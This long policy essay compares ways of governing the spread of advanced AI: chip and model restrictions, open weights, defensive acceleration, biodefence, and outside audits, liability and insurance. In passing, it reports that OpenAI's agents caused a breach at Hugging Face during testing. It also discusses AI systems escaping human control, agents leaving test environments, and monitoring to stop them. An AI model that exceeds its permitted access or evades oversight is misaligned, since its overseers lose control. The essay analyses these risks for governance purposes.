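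In November OpenAI offered a stronger specialised model to some Red customers first. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that the model found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. In a search costing $1.2 million, OpenAI also prepared patches for 948 potential flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Heim and Pilz want leaders to do this kind of defensive work during the critical period.

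Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint gets stronger as open-weight models improve. Restricting a model helps defenders while attackers lack a comparable one, but once attackers have one, the limits mainly affect people who obey the rules.

Publishing a model's weights makes these restrictions useless for that model because nobody can withdraw the copies. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore would rule out publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. Developers could still publish many weaker or less dangerous models under such a rule. But an American rule would not bind Chinese developers, who publish some of the strongest open-weight models.

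### Whether self-improvement makes a lead permanent

Some people, including Hendrycks and colleagues, think the first developer to automate AI research could stay ahead indefinitely. Suppose automation makes a laboratory's research ten times as fast, and its nearest competitor needs six more months to automate. In those months the leader makes progress that would previously have taken five years. It then has better automated researchers than the competitor, so it may keep improving faster.

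Parker Whitfill, an economist, doubts that this would secure a lead. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A competitor could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. OpenAI would have to stop competitors from using GPT-8 this way, and Whitfill asks how it could do so legally or technically.

One answer is for OpenAI to keep GPT-8 for its own research and sell a weaker model. It could also sell GPT-8 but limit how much customers can run it, which would matter if automated research takes a lot of compute. Someone could still steal the model. Whitfill's example also has a gap, because OpenAI has GPT-8 too and had it first. The competitor gets ahead only if it can build GPT-9 sooner, perhaps by buying more chips with the money it saved.

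A simple calculation shows how the speed of research and the speed of copying interact. Suppose that the leader's research adds 10 points a year to its capability on some scale, while the follower's own research adds 4. The follower also copies, closing the gap at a rate of 50 per cent a year. The gap then settles at 12 points, where copying gains the follower 6 points a year and exactly makes up for its slower research. In symbols, the gap settles at

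*G* = (*g* − *h*) / *d*

where *g* is the leader's yearly gain from research, *h* is the follower's and *d* is the rate of copying.

If automation doubles the leader's gain to 20 points and leaves the follower's at 4, the gap grows to 32 points, which puts the follower about 19 months behind at the leader's new speed, compared with 14 before. If the follower also automates and doubles its own gain, the gap is 24 points and the follower is again 14 months behind. In both cases the gap stops growing because a bigger lead gives the follower more to copy. The gap in points would grow without limit if the leader's research kept accelerating and the follower could not match it, even if the delay in months stayed the same.

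In this calculation, copying alone never puts the follower ahead, because there is nothing left to copy once the gap closes. So Whitfill is right that automation doesn't guarantee an ever-growing lead, but his example doesn't show that followers will overtake. Chip controls widen the gap by lowering *h*, and security does so by lowering *d*. The gap would narrow if there were a limit to how useful better performance can be, because the leader would have little left to gain.

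Money could also make a lead last. RAND has modelled how economic feedback might turn a temporary lead in AI into a lasting constraint on a rival, through gaps in technology, deployment, hardware and sometimes capital. For example, if better AI earns more money and that money buys more chips, the leader's research can stay faster than its rivals' even when its ideas leak.

Even a permanent lead might not let one country dominate the others. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the case for racing also assumes AI could give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. A one-year lead might be enough if AI could disable an enemy's weapons, but not if it only made the leader's economy grow faster.

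### Concentrated power and faster rivals

Critics object that restriction concentrates power. OpenAI decides who counts as a trusted defender, and a company that withholds its best model from customers can still use it itself. Supporters reply that restrictions can be narrow, that access can widen in stages, and that governments can supervise the companies closely. Heim and Pilz want particularly strong oversight of the leading companies because those companies will usually reach dangerous capabilities first. Fist and colleagues reject any new regulator that is likely to concentrate power in a few companies. These replies are more convincing for a hacking tool than for automated AI research, where the company would be withholding the general ability to build better AI, which could increase its advantage over everyone else.

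Another objection is that restriction makes rivals work harder. Chinese companies stepped up work on their own chips after the 2022 controls, and Huawei made significant progress with its Ascend 910C. Supporters of the controls can point out that the Chinese government resisted H200 imports even after Washington allowed them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said that China had largely refused delivery before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). So relaxing the controls now might do little to slow China's chip industry. But China's resistance to imports doesn't show how much of its determination to make its own chips came from the controls in the first place.

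Rivals might also try to stop the leader by force, especially if they believe its lead would be permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore reject an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence. They expect states to deter such attempts by threatening sabotage, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A reader of Hendrycks's post on the paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, objected that cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that there are dozens of large data centre sites. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents deterrence as promising but warns that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would risk nuclear escalation. Better security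 would make the leader's models harder to steal, but it could also make rivals more likely to rely on this more dangerous threat.

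## The case for accepting spread and strengthening defences

Supporters of this view think restrictions on chips and models can slow the spread of dangerous capabilities but can't stop it. They argue that a government relying on restriction alone will be unprepared when hackers and terrorists get what it tried to withhold. Supporters would therefore put most of the effort into making computer systems and public health harder to damage, whoever has the AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation and defines it as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread.

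*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) contrasts two sets of assumptions about AI development. Under "Big Compute", the most capable models need enormous data centres. Regulators then have only a few developers to watch, can estimate a model's danger from its training compute, and can find the chips. Under "Proliferation", models get smaller, easier to hide and easier to improve after training. Developers can train them on scattered computers, and anyone can download them. A rule that applies only above some amount of training compute would miss a small but dangerous model.

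Kembery also describes a "slipstream effect". If frontier models automate AI research and find more efficient algorithms, and those algorithms leak, other developers will need less compute to reach a dangerous capability. Self-improvement at the frontier could therefore speed up the spread of dangerous capabilities. In 2024, Kembery was unsure how quickly models would shrink. He doesn't want governments to give up on control, and proposes that they oversee access, scattered compute and information security as well as large data centres.

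### AI as normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to take decades, because organisations must change how they work before they get much use from a new technology. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, until owners rebuilt their factories around production lines. Organisations change even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

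Slow adoption gives people time to correct the mistakes of legitimate users, but it does not restrain attackers, who can use a new model on the day they get it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in a follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. To address misuse, they make a separate argument about where defences work best.

A persuasive email can be used to sell shoes or steal passwords. The harm depends on what the sender does next, which a model can't detect when asked to write the email. Training models to refuse such requests will therefore either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whichever model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in this kind of resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

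They also argue that non-proliferation makes society more fragile. If everyone relies on the same few models, one flaw can affect every product built on them, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread widely in the 2000s. If a government has relied on restriction and neglected other defences, a single stolen model or a cheaper training method can expose the whole country at once.

Kapoor and Narayanan also object on political grounds. Restrictions on models burden the people who make a tool rather than the criminals who misuse it, and strict enforcement would let officials decide which models anyone may publish. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan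 acknowledge a case that went the other way, in which Americans accepted more surveillance by the FBI after terrorists began using dynamite.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues for a similar policy without assuming that AI will change society slowly. She distinguishes the best existing model from a fixed level of ability. The best model costs more to train each year, so few companies can build one and governments can watch them. But any fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, keeps getting cheaper. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, and would still miss some bombs.

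Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it is widely available. Governments can lengthen it by improving tests and forecasts, so that it begins earlier, and by keeping new models private for a year or two, so that it ends later. Toner therefore supports temporary restrictions, but she rejects trying to hold a capability back indefinitely, which she takes Hendrycks and colleagues to propose.

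The buffer resembles Heim and Pilz's critical period, but they emphasise what a leader can do with its stronger model. Much of what Toner suggests, such as stockpiling protective equipment and planning how the economy would recover from a large cyberattack, needs no AI. When she wrote, OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. She concluded that the buffer for this capability had already begun.

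### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also cares about who controls the defences. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he calls for speeding up technologies that protect more than they harm, provided they don't increase a central authority's power. He calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He thinks defence and decentralisation support each other, because easy defence lets small communities stay independent, whereas easy attack is likely to lead to conflict and then rule by the strongest.

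Buterin defends each part of the idea by describing what would happen without it. If people sped up all technology equally, attackers might gain more than defenders. If they relied on a central protector, they would have no defence against the protector itself. If they slowed technology down, they would lose its benefits, and whoever cheated most would get ahead.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one AI developer gets far ahead of the rest, so the spread of AI is itself a form of protection. This contradicts the argument that a comfortable lead makes everyone safer. He still wants superintelligence to come later, and doesn't think publishing a model excuses speeding up frontier AI development.

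### The case for open weights

Some people favour open-weight models because they think the spread of capabilities is good, and would favour them even if governments could prevent that spread. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and the Chinese developer Z.AI produced the framework jointly.

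Open weights increase competition because small companies can build on a published model without paying to train their own. They also let outside researchers check a developer's claims, and some research on how models work internally is possible only with access to the weights. Open weights also spread power more widely. A hospital or a government can run a model on its own machines, keep its data there and adapt the model to a language that large developers neglect. Security teams can also run their own models, so they depend less on a few companies' decisions about who counts as a trusted defender.

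Z.AI publishes models and has a commercial interest in this argument, but Tse and colleagues openly acknowledge the drawbacks. Nobody can withdraw a published model, and even harmless retraining can weaken its safeguards. If someone finds a flaw, the developer can issue a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. Tse and colleagues think the largest models are at risk of misuse mainly by well-resourced attackers, because running and altering these models takes a lot of compute and expertise.

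They leave loss of control out of the framework because they find no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor are less confident. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they favour open models but warn that releasing them could make a superintelligence harder to control.

### From early access to patched systems

This approach has worked best in software security. Fuzzers, which feed odd inputs to software until something breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders gained more from fuzzers than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. They admit that the early internet was less secure, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

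With a frontier model, the defence would go through these steps:

1. A developer finds that its new model is good at discovering software flaws and gives selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing and OpenAI with Daybreak.
2. The defenders run the model over important code.
3. The people who maintain the code check which of the reported flaws are real, write patches and publish them.
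4. Every organisation that uses the software installs the patches.

The defence succeeds if most organisations finish the last step before attackers have a comparable model.

Strengthening defences can stall early for lack of money. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, did better the more its testers spent running it. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Drew Breunig's conclusion from this finding that defenders must spend more on discovering ways to break in than attackers will spend on using them. A large company may be able to afford that, but a volunteer who maintains a small library can't. The volunteer may also get more reports of flaws than one person can check.

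The last step, installing the patch, is probably the hardest. A published patch shows attackers where the older version was weak, so an organisation that doesn't install it may be in more danger than before. A hospital may be unable to switch off a scanner for an update, or the manufacturer may have stopped supplying updates. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and call Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants "important but insufficient". OpenAI's 948 patches for potential flaws in the Linux kernel suggest that the earlier steps can go quickly, but the patches don't protect machines that aren't updated.

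In the longer run, Buterin expects developers to find the flaws in their software before they release it, once good flaw-finding models are available to everyone. According to Bankless, he also expects AI to speed up the use of formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Such a proof is only as good as the specification, and Buterin accepts that people's intentions are hard to write down. He thinks this matters less for basic protections, such as keeping intruders out of a critical machine. His evidence that software is getting safer is weak, since it is a chart of falling error rates based on a survey by an AI research tool. Even if he is right about new software, much of the old code will stay in use for years.

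### Why biology takes longer

Once someone has written a software patch, copying it to another computer costs almost nothing, but each building needs its own air filter. Many defences against disease are physical like this, so a buffer of a few months that is long enough for a software update may be far too short to put them in place.

Governments can act soonest on the physical steps of an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that someone planning a biological attack needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that written instructions don't convey. Governments can require companies that make DNA to screen orders, and track who has dangerous materials. Toner adds better disease monitoring, vaccines that work against many pathogens and the capacity to make them quickly. Some of this requires clinical trials and new factories.

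Buterin estimates the combined effect of such measures on airborne diseases. Better indoor air might cut transmission to a quarter. If infected people learned of their infection at once and stayed at home, that might cut the remainder to a third, and a modest boost to the immune system could divide it by another 1.5. Together these give an 18-fold reduction, within Buterin's range of about 10 to 20. He says this would stop even measles.

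By the usual estimate, one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to one or fewer, which would stop cases growing, but a tenfold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and cases would still grow. Buterin's claim therefore holds only towards the top of his range, and only if nearly everyone adopts all three measures.

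### Who pays for defences

Any number of people can use the same patch, vaccine recipe or method for keeping an AI agent within its instructions, so the knowledge behind a defence can spread as easily as the knowledge behind an attack. Willison notes that money spent on securing an open-source library protects everyone who uses it.

For the same reason, each user would rather someone else paid. A company that searches a shared library for flaws bears the whole cost, while its competitors get the same protection for free. It could keep the results secret and sell them, as Romer's theory would suggest, but then fewer people would be protected. Frontier developers face a similar choice with safety research. They fund some of it because failures delay their own products, but they have little reason to consider the benefit to everyone else.

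Buterin thinks his kind of defence is especially hard to fund because avoiding central control rules out many ordinary business models. Some private money goes to defence. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, launched a programme inspired by his original essay, according to 80,000 Hours. But startups need paying customers, and many of the worst-defended organisations can't afford to buy their products.

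Public money could pay for these defences. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and they would extend rewards for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products. They would also fund research on how attackers actually use AI, since little is known about it. Toner proposes training the operators of critical infrastructure and building up medical stockpiles. Much of this would also help against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics. It therefore meets a test that Fist and colleagues set for AI policy, that a measure should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.

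Someone has to decide which projects get the money. Buterin distrusts central planners, but admits that earlier attempts to let communities decide became popularity contests. In his latest scheme, "deep funding", human jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third and by how much. Competing AI models then estimate the answers to the remaining questions, and the models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight. This could divide a budget among projects, but someone would still have to provide the money.

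Kapoor and Narayanan think governments have neglected resilience because it is hard to organise. Congress must provide money, agencies must cooperate, and many local bodies must act, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. This difficulty is also a reason to doubt their proposal. They argue that governments would struggle to enforce non-proliferation, but a government that can't organise ordinary defences won't achieve resilience either.

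### Loss of control and shrinking buffers

Defences built against criminals may not stop an AI system that has escaped human control. Defenders can use the same widely available model as a criminal, or a better one, but a self-improving system might be more capable than anything they have. People have long experience with the misuse of new tools, but no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Toner says her argument doesn't cover systems that escape human control.

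Narayanan and Kapoor think the same defences would help against both. Catastrophic misalignment means that an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent. They call this risk "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further observations ruled out a collision. They also expect organisations to give an AI system power only after it has proved reliable in less important work, so a system that took its orders too literally would fail early.

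The Hugging Face breach is a problem for that last argument, because OpenAI's agents did the damage while the company was still testing them, and slow adoption does not protect against a failure inside a laboratory. The breach fits the argument for general defences better, since stronger security at Hugging Face would have helped against agents as much as against criminals.

Buterin responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in 2030. He objects that the leading AI in the scenario becomes vastly more powerful while everyone else's defences hardly change. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories, the second strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings. A good chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already had a strong position to lose.

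Buterin says this works only if the leading AI does not control local security forces everywhere, cannot disable all other defences at once, and cannot persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. These conditions would be hard to meet if self-improvement put one system far ahead, so his answer depends on other developers staying close behind. He calls his arguments speculative.

Faster progress also leaves less time to adapt. Suppose that attackers will have a comparable model in eight months, and that defenders need three months to find and fix the flaws and organisations need four more to install the patches. The work is then finished a month early. Now suppose that faster AI research gives attackers the model in four months, and that better AI also halves the time for finding and fixing. If installation still takes four months, the work takes five and a half months and finishes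 six weeks late. To finish in time, defenders also need AI to speed up installation, the slowest step. Eight months may also be too optimistic, since Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most.

Toner concedes that the buffers may be too short. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and systems that people can't control, she doesn't like the chances of avoiding catastrophe. Buterin calls this lack of time the most compelling criticism he has received. If liability rules proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep working, and the approval would cover every chip or none, so that no army could get an exemption.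 Buterin regards even this as a stopgap, because he expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now.

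## The case for liability and many independent checkers

Better defences limit the damage a dangerous model can do, but they give its developer no new reason to be careful. Supporters of liability want developers to pay for the harm they cause, so that preventing it saves them money. They also want competing outside bodies to check developers' work, because they doubt officials know enough to write detailed rules for research that changes from month to month.

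The policy writer Dean Ball makes the case for outside checking in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. He writes that, in early 2026, frontier models had no safety or security standards, nobody had to test AI systems that other AI systems had engineered, and no specific law limited what a laboratory could do with the results of self-improvement. Ball still opposes imposing such standards for now, because he thinks that officials would probably make safety practices worse and that more advanced AI will change both what standards can achieve and what people want from them.

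California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally, but let them choose the safeguards. Ball sees some merit in this freedom. He is more troubled that nobody checks whether developers follow their own plans. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model after California's disclosure rules took effect, people were left to argue online about whether the company had complied.

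Ball's model is the financial audit. Private firms check a public company's accounts against principles written by a private nonprofit that a federal regulator oversees. He puts the average fee at under 0.1 per cent of revenue, though he got the figure from an AI agent's analysis and a quick web search. At that rate, a developer with revenue of $500 million would pay less than $500,000 a year.

However, AI auditors have no rules for measuring whether a model is safe that compare with accountants' long-established rules for measuring income. The California Chamber of Commerce raised this objection to AB 1405, a state bill to register AI auditors. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's witness called the bill premature and warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality.

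### How a market for checking would work

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious system in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government would set the outcomes regulation must achieve and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. These regulators would compete to find good methods, and Clark and Hadfield hope this competition would attract money and talent to the problem. The system would differ from self-regulation because the government would still set the goals.

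Suppose a government requires that AI agents almost never leave their test environments without permission. One private regulator might watch all network traffic, while another might plant fake targets and see whether agents attack them. A developer could hire whichever suited its systems better. The government would judge both regulators by how often their clients' agents escaped, and would not need to know which method was better.

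Recent state laws show how parts of such a system could work. Under California's SB 813, the Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must show their qualifications and describe the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must also consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, how they manage conflicts of interest and whether the companies they assess control them.

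The developer pays for the independent check. California allows a designated organisation to charge market rates, but the fee can't depend on what the organisation finds. Illinois has the same rule in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which also forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Illinois doesn't license auditors, so the developer must find one with demonstrated competence and access to experts in frontier AI safety.

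Illinois goes further on access by requiring the developer to give the auditor everything the auditor reasonably needs, including full versions of documents the developer published with redactions. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict copying or note-taking.

The auditor then checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, one of which is to follow its own published safety framework. The framework must cover risks from internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The audit therefore extends to the work where self-improvement happens. But the developer sets its own danger thresholds, so it could pass the audit by following a weak framework.

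Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who are not entitled to the full report. The attorney general can sue a developer that has broken the law for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A bad audit does not in itself stop the developer from training or using a model.

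A developer might accept closer checking in return for protection in court. An early version of SB 813 offered this, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a person sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case.

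The weaker benefit gives developers less reason to seek an audit that California law doesn't require. But a stronger benefit would have made a certificate valuable in lawsuits even if the auditor had barely looked. The more legal protection a government offers, the more closely it has to supervise the people who grant the certificates.

### What binds developers in late 2026

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, the requirement applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates also wanted audits in the California and New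 York laws, but neither final law included them. It estimates that the delay before the Illinois requirement starts gives the AI safety community about a year and a half to develop the necessary expertise.

California's two new laws regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state then has a year to decide how it will choose and remove verification organisations.

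California must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law, and the public will be able to report misconduct by these auditors. Illinois' first compulsory audits could therefore take place a year before California's registry opens.

At the federal level, commitments are still voluntary. President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor to assess it, and have a board committee receive the reports. The one-page accord says only that it may make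 sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

The signatories don't have to share an auditor or use the same tests, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. But the White House announced after a 3 December meeting with administration officials that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have the board committees meet by the January date. A company that misses these deadlines would break a promise to the president, but the accord doesn't make doing so illegal.

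The pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to embed outside evaluators are voluntary too. Permanent access suits AI research better than a yearly audit, because a company could train a model, use it to build the next one and retire it between two audits. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

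METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that outside access can be useful even when the public sees little of the evidence. But Anthropic agreed to the assessment, and the laboratories that most need one may be the least willing to allow it.

OpenAI has proposed shared technical standards that each country would adopt individually. Countries would keep their own regulators and courts, but developers would face similar requirements everywhere without the need for a world regulator. The value of the standards would depend on who wrote them and how seriously each country enforced them.

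In October, Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. A federal law could replace the Illinois audits. SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a federal law that Illinois has designated, but only if the federal requirements, including those for independent audits, are substantially equivalent or stricter.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

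Audits can miss things, and a developer can obey every rule and still cause harm. Liability gives the developer a reason to prevent accidents that no auditor or official foresaw. In most cases an injured person would have to sue for negligence, which means proving that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Both are hard to prove when the evidence is inside a laboratory and experts disagree about what reasonable care requires.

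Audits could make these cases easier to decide. Illinois law requires developers to keep the full audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. If a court ordered a developer to produce a report that had warned of the fault behind an accident, the developer could hardly claim that nobody knew about it. The law gives injured people no new right to sue when a developer breaks it, but it leaves their existing rights in place.

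The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed stronger rules in a 2024 article on tort law, which covers compensation for injuries. He would treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as courts already treat blasting with explosives. The developer would then be strictly liable, meaning it would pay for the harm its system caused even if it had been careful. The injured person would no longer have to show what a more careful laboratory would have done.

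Weil also deals with disasters so large that no developer could pay for them afterwards. He would let courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked a much larger one, even if it had not acted maliciously or recklessly. Suppose that a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million. If the same project has a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident that reveals the danger, punitive damages of $1 billion after the smaller accident would make the developer's expected payment $100 million as well:

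1/10 × $1 billion = 1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $100 million

The developer would then have a financial reason to consider the larger disaster before it happened. But a court would have to estimate both probabilities, and experts' estimates of the chance of disaster might differ by a factor of a hundred. The method also works only if a smaller accident happens first.

Weil would combine liability with compulsory insurance. A developer without enough money can't compensate the people it injures, and its owners may take greater risks because they lose no more than the company is worth. The developer would therefore have to find an insurer able and willing to cover its possible liability, and would need more cover for more dangerous models. If it couldn't find cover it could afford, it would have to make the project safer or drop it.

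Insurance also gives the developer a reason to act before an accident. Suppose an insurer offers $1 billion of cover and thinks there is a 2 per cent chance each year of having to pay all of it. It must charge at least $20 million a year to break even. If better monitoring halves the risk, the break-even premium falls to $10 million, so the developer gains even if it spends $5 million on the monitoring. The insurer needs a reliable audit to know whether the monitoring works, and it loses money if the auditor is too lenient.

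*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes how markets can govern AI alongside conventional regulation by measuring and pricing risk, and notes that such schemes can range from self-governance to government mandates with penalties. Insurance can serve this purpose only if insurers can estimate the risk, and they have almost no record of severe AI accidents. A premium based on guesswork could be too high for a safe developer or too low for a dangerous one. Neither SB 315 nor SB 813 requires developers to buy insurance.

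American nuclear power offers a precedent. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all operators contribute to a common pool. A similar pool for AI developers would give each member a reason to care about the others' safety, and perhaps to demand that the others be audited. However, the nuclear scheme limits what the industry has to pay, and a similar limit for AI would leave the public to bear the largest harms.

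### How checking could fail

A developer that chooses its own auditor can replace one that finds too many problems. Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the result, but an auditor hoping for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing had a similar problem. Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, large consulting fees on top of its audit fees. Congress responded by giving independent directors the power to choose a public company's auditor and creating a public board to inspect audit firms.

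The White House accord includes independent board committees but no public inspectors. Independent directors are not a complete check, since they also want the company to succeed. A state could go further by assigning each developer an auditor and paying the auditors from a levy on all developers. Illinois already has part of such a system, because large developers must share the cost of administering SB 315.

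An auditor may also hope for a job at the company it is checking. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. According to the digest reproduced by CalMatters, the final law instead forbids them to seek or accept such a job while taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore join the developer soon after signing the audit report. Restoring the 12-month ban would prevent this, but it would also make it harder to recruit auditors from the few people who understand frontier AI.

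Competition can make checkers more lenient, since developers may prefer whichever one requires least. Under Clark and Hadfield's design, the government prevents this by holding private regulators to the outcomes it sets. California's agency must develop procedures for suspending or removing a verification organisation, and consider faults such as misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and failure to follow proper standards.

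Judging checkers by their clients' accidents works best when accidents happen often enough to count. If one checker's clients lose control of twice as many agents as another's, a government can see that something is wrong. But a strict checker and a careless one might both go ten years without a catastrophe, and a single catastrophe could be irreversible. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances, and this seems to be one of the hard cases. A licensing agency would need other evidence, such as reports of near misses or the results of some audits repeated by a second team.

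Agreed standards would make a lenient audit easier to recognise, but writing them may take years. An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission and included assessments against "advanced safety standards", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law instead has the agency consider existing standards and convene working groups to identify suitable ones. Companies could write standards together, as the accord's signatories have promised to do, but cooperation among competitors can break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

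Using many checkers also divides the evidence among them. Two auditors at different laboratories might each see the same minor oddity in an AI agent's behaviour without knowing that the other had seen it. Incident reports can bring some of this evidence together. Illinois developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and from 2029 the emergency agency must give the governor and legislature a yearly report on what it has reviewed. But the law's definition excludes many near misses, because a loss of control counts only if it involves a death or an injury.

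A developer could also move its riskiest research to the country with the least demanding auditors. OpenAI's common standards would reduce the incentive to move if countries enforced them. Hadfield and Clark suggest that regulatory markets could support global trade rules and work for China as well as Western countries. For instance, a government might accept a foreign audit only if it had approved the auditor. Sellers would then need a credible audit to enter its market, much as aircraft exporters need safety certificates. But a laboratory that kept its best model for its own research would not need an audit of that model, because it would not be selling it.

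Some developers would remain outside every scheme. SB 315's audits cover only companies above both its compute and revenue thresholds, so a small company or a rich one with an efficient training method could escape them. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity. A secret project will not invite auditors, and a court judgment has little effect on a developer that has no money or is beyond the court's reach.

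Supporters can extend the system by making audits a condition of doing business. Governments could buy only audited models, and cloud providers could ask for proof of audit and insurance before renting out large numbers of chips. A threshold based on what a model can do would also catch small but dangerous models, although someone would have to test them first. These conditions would not reach a group that runs a published model on its own machines, so advocates of liability have to rely on the chip controls or public defences that the other views propose for such cases.

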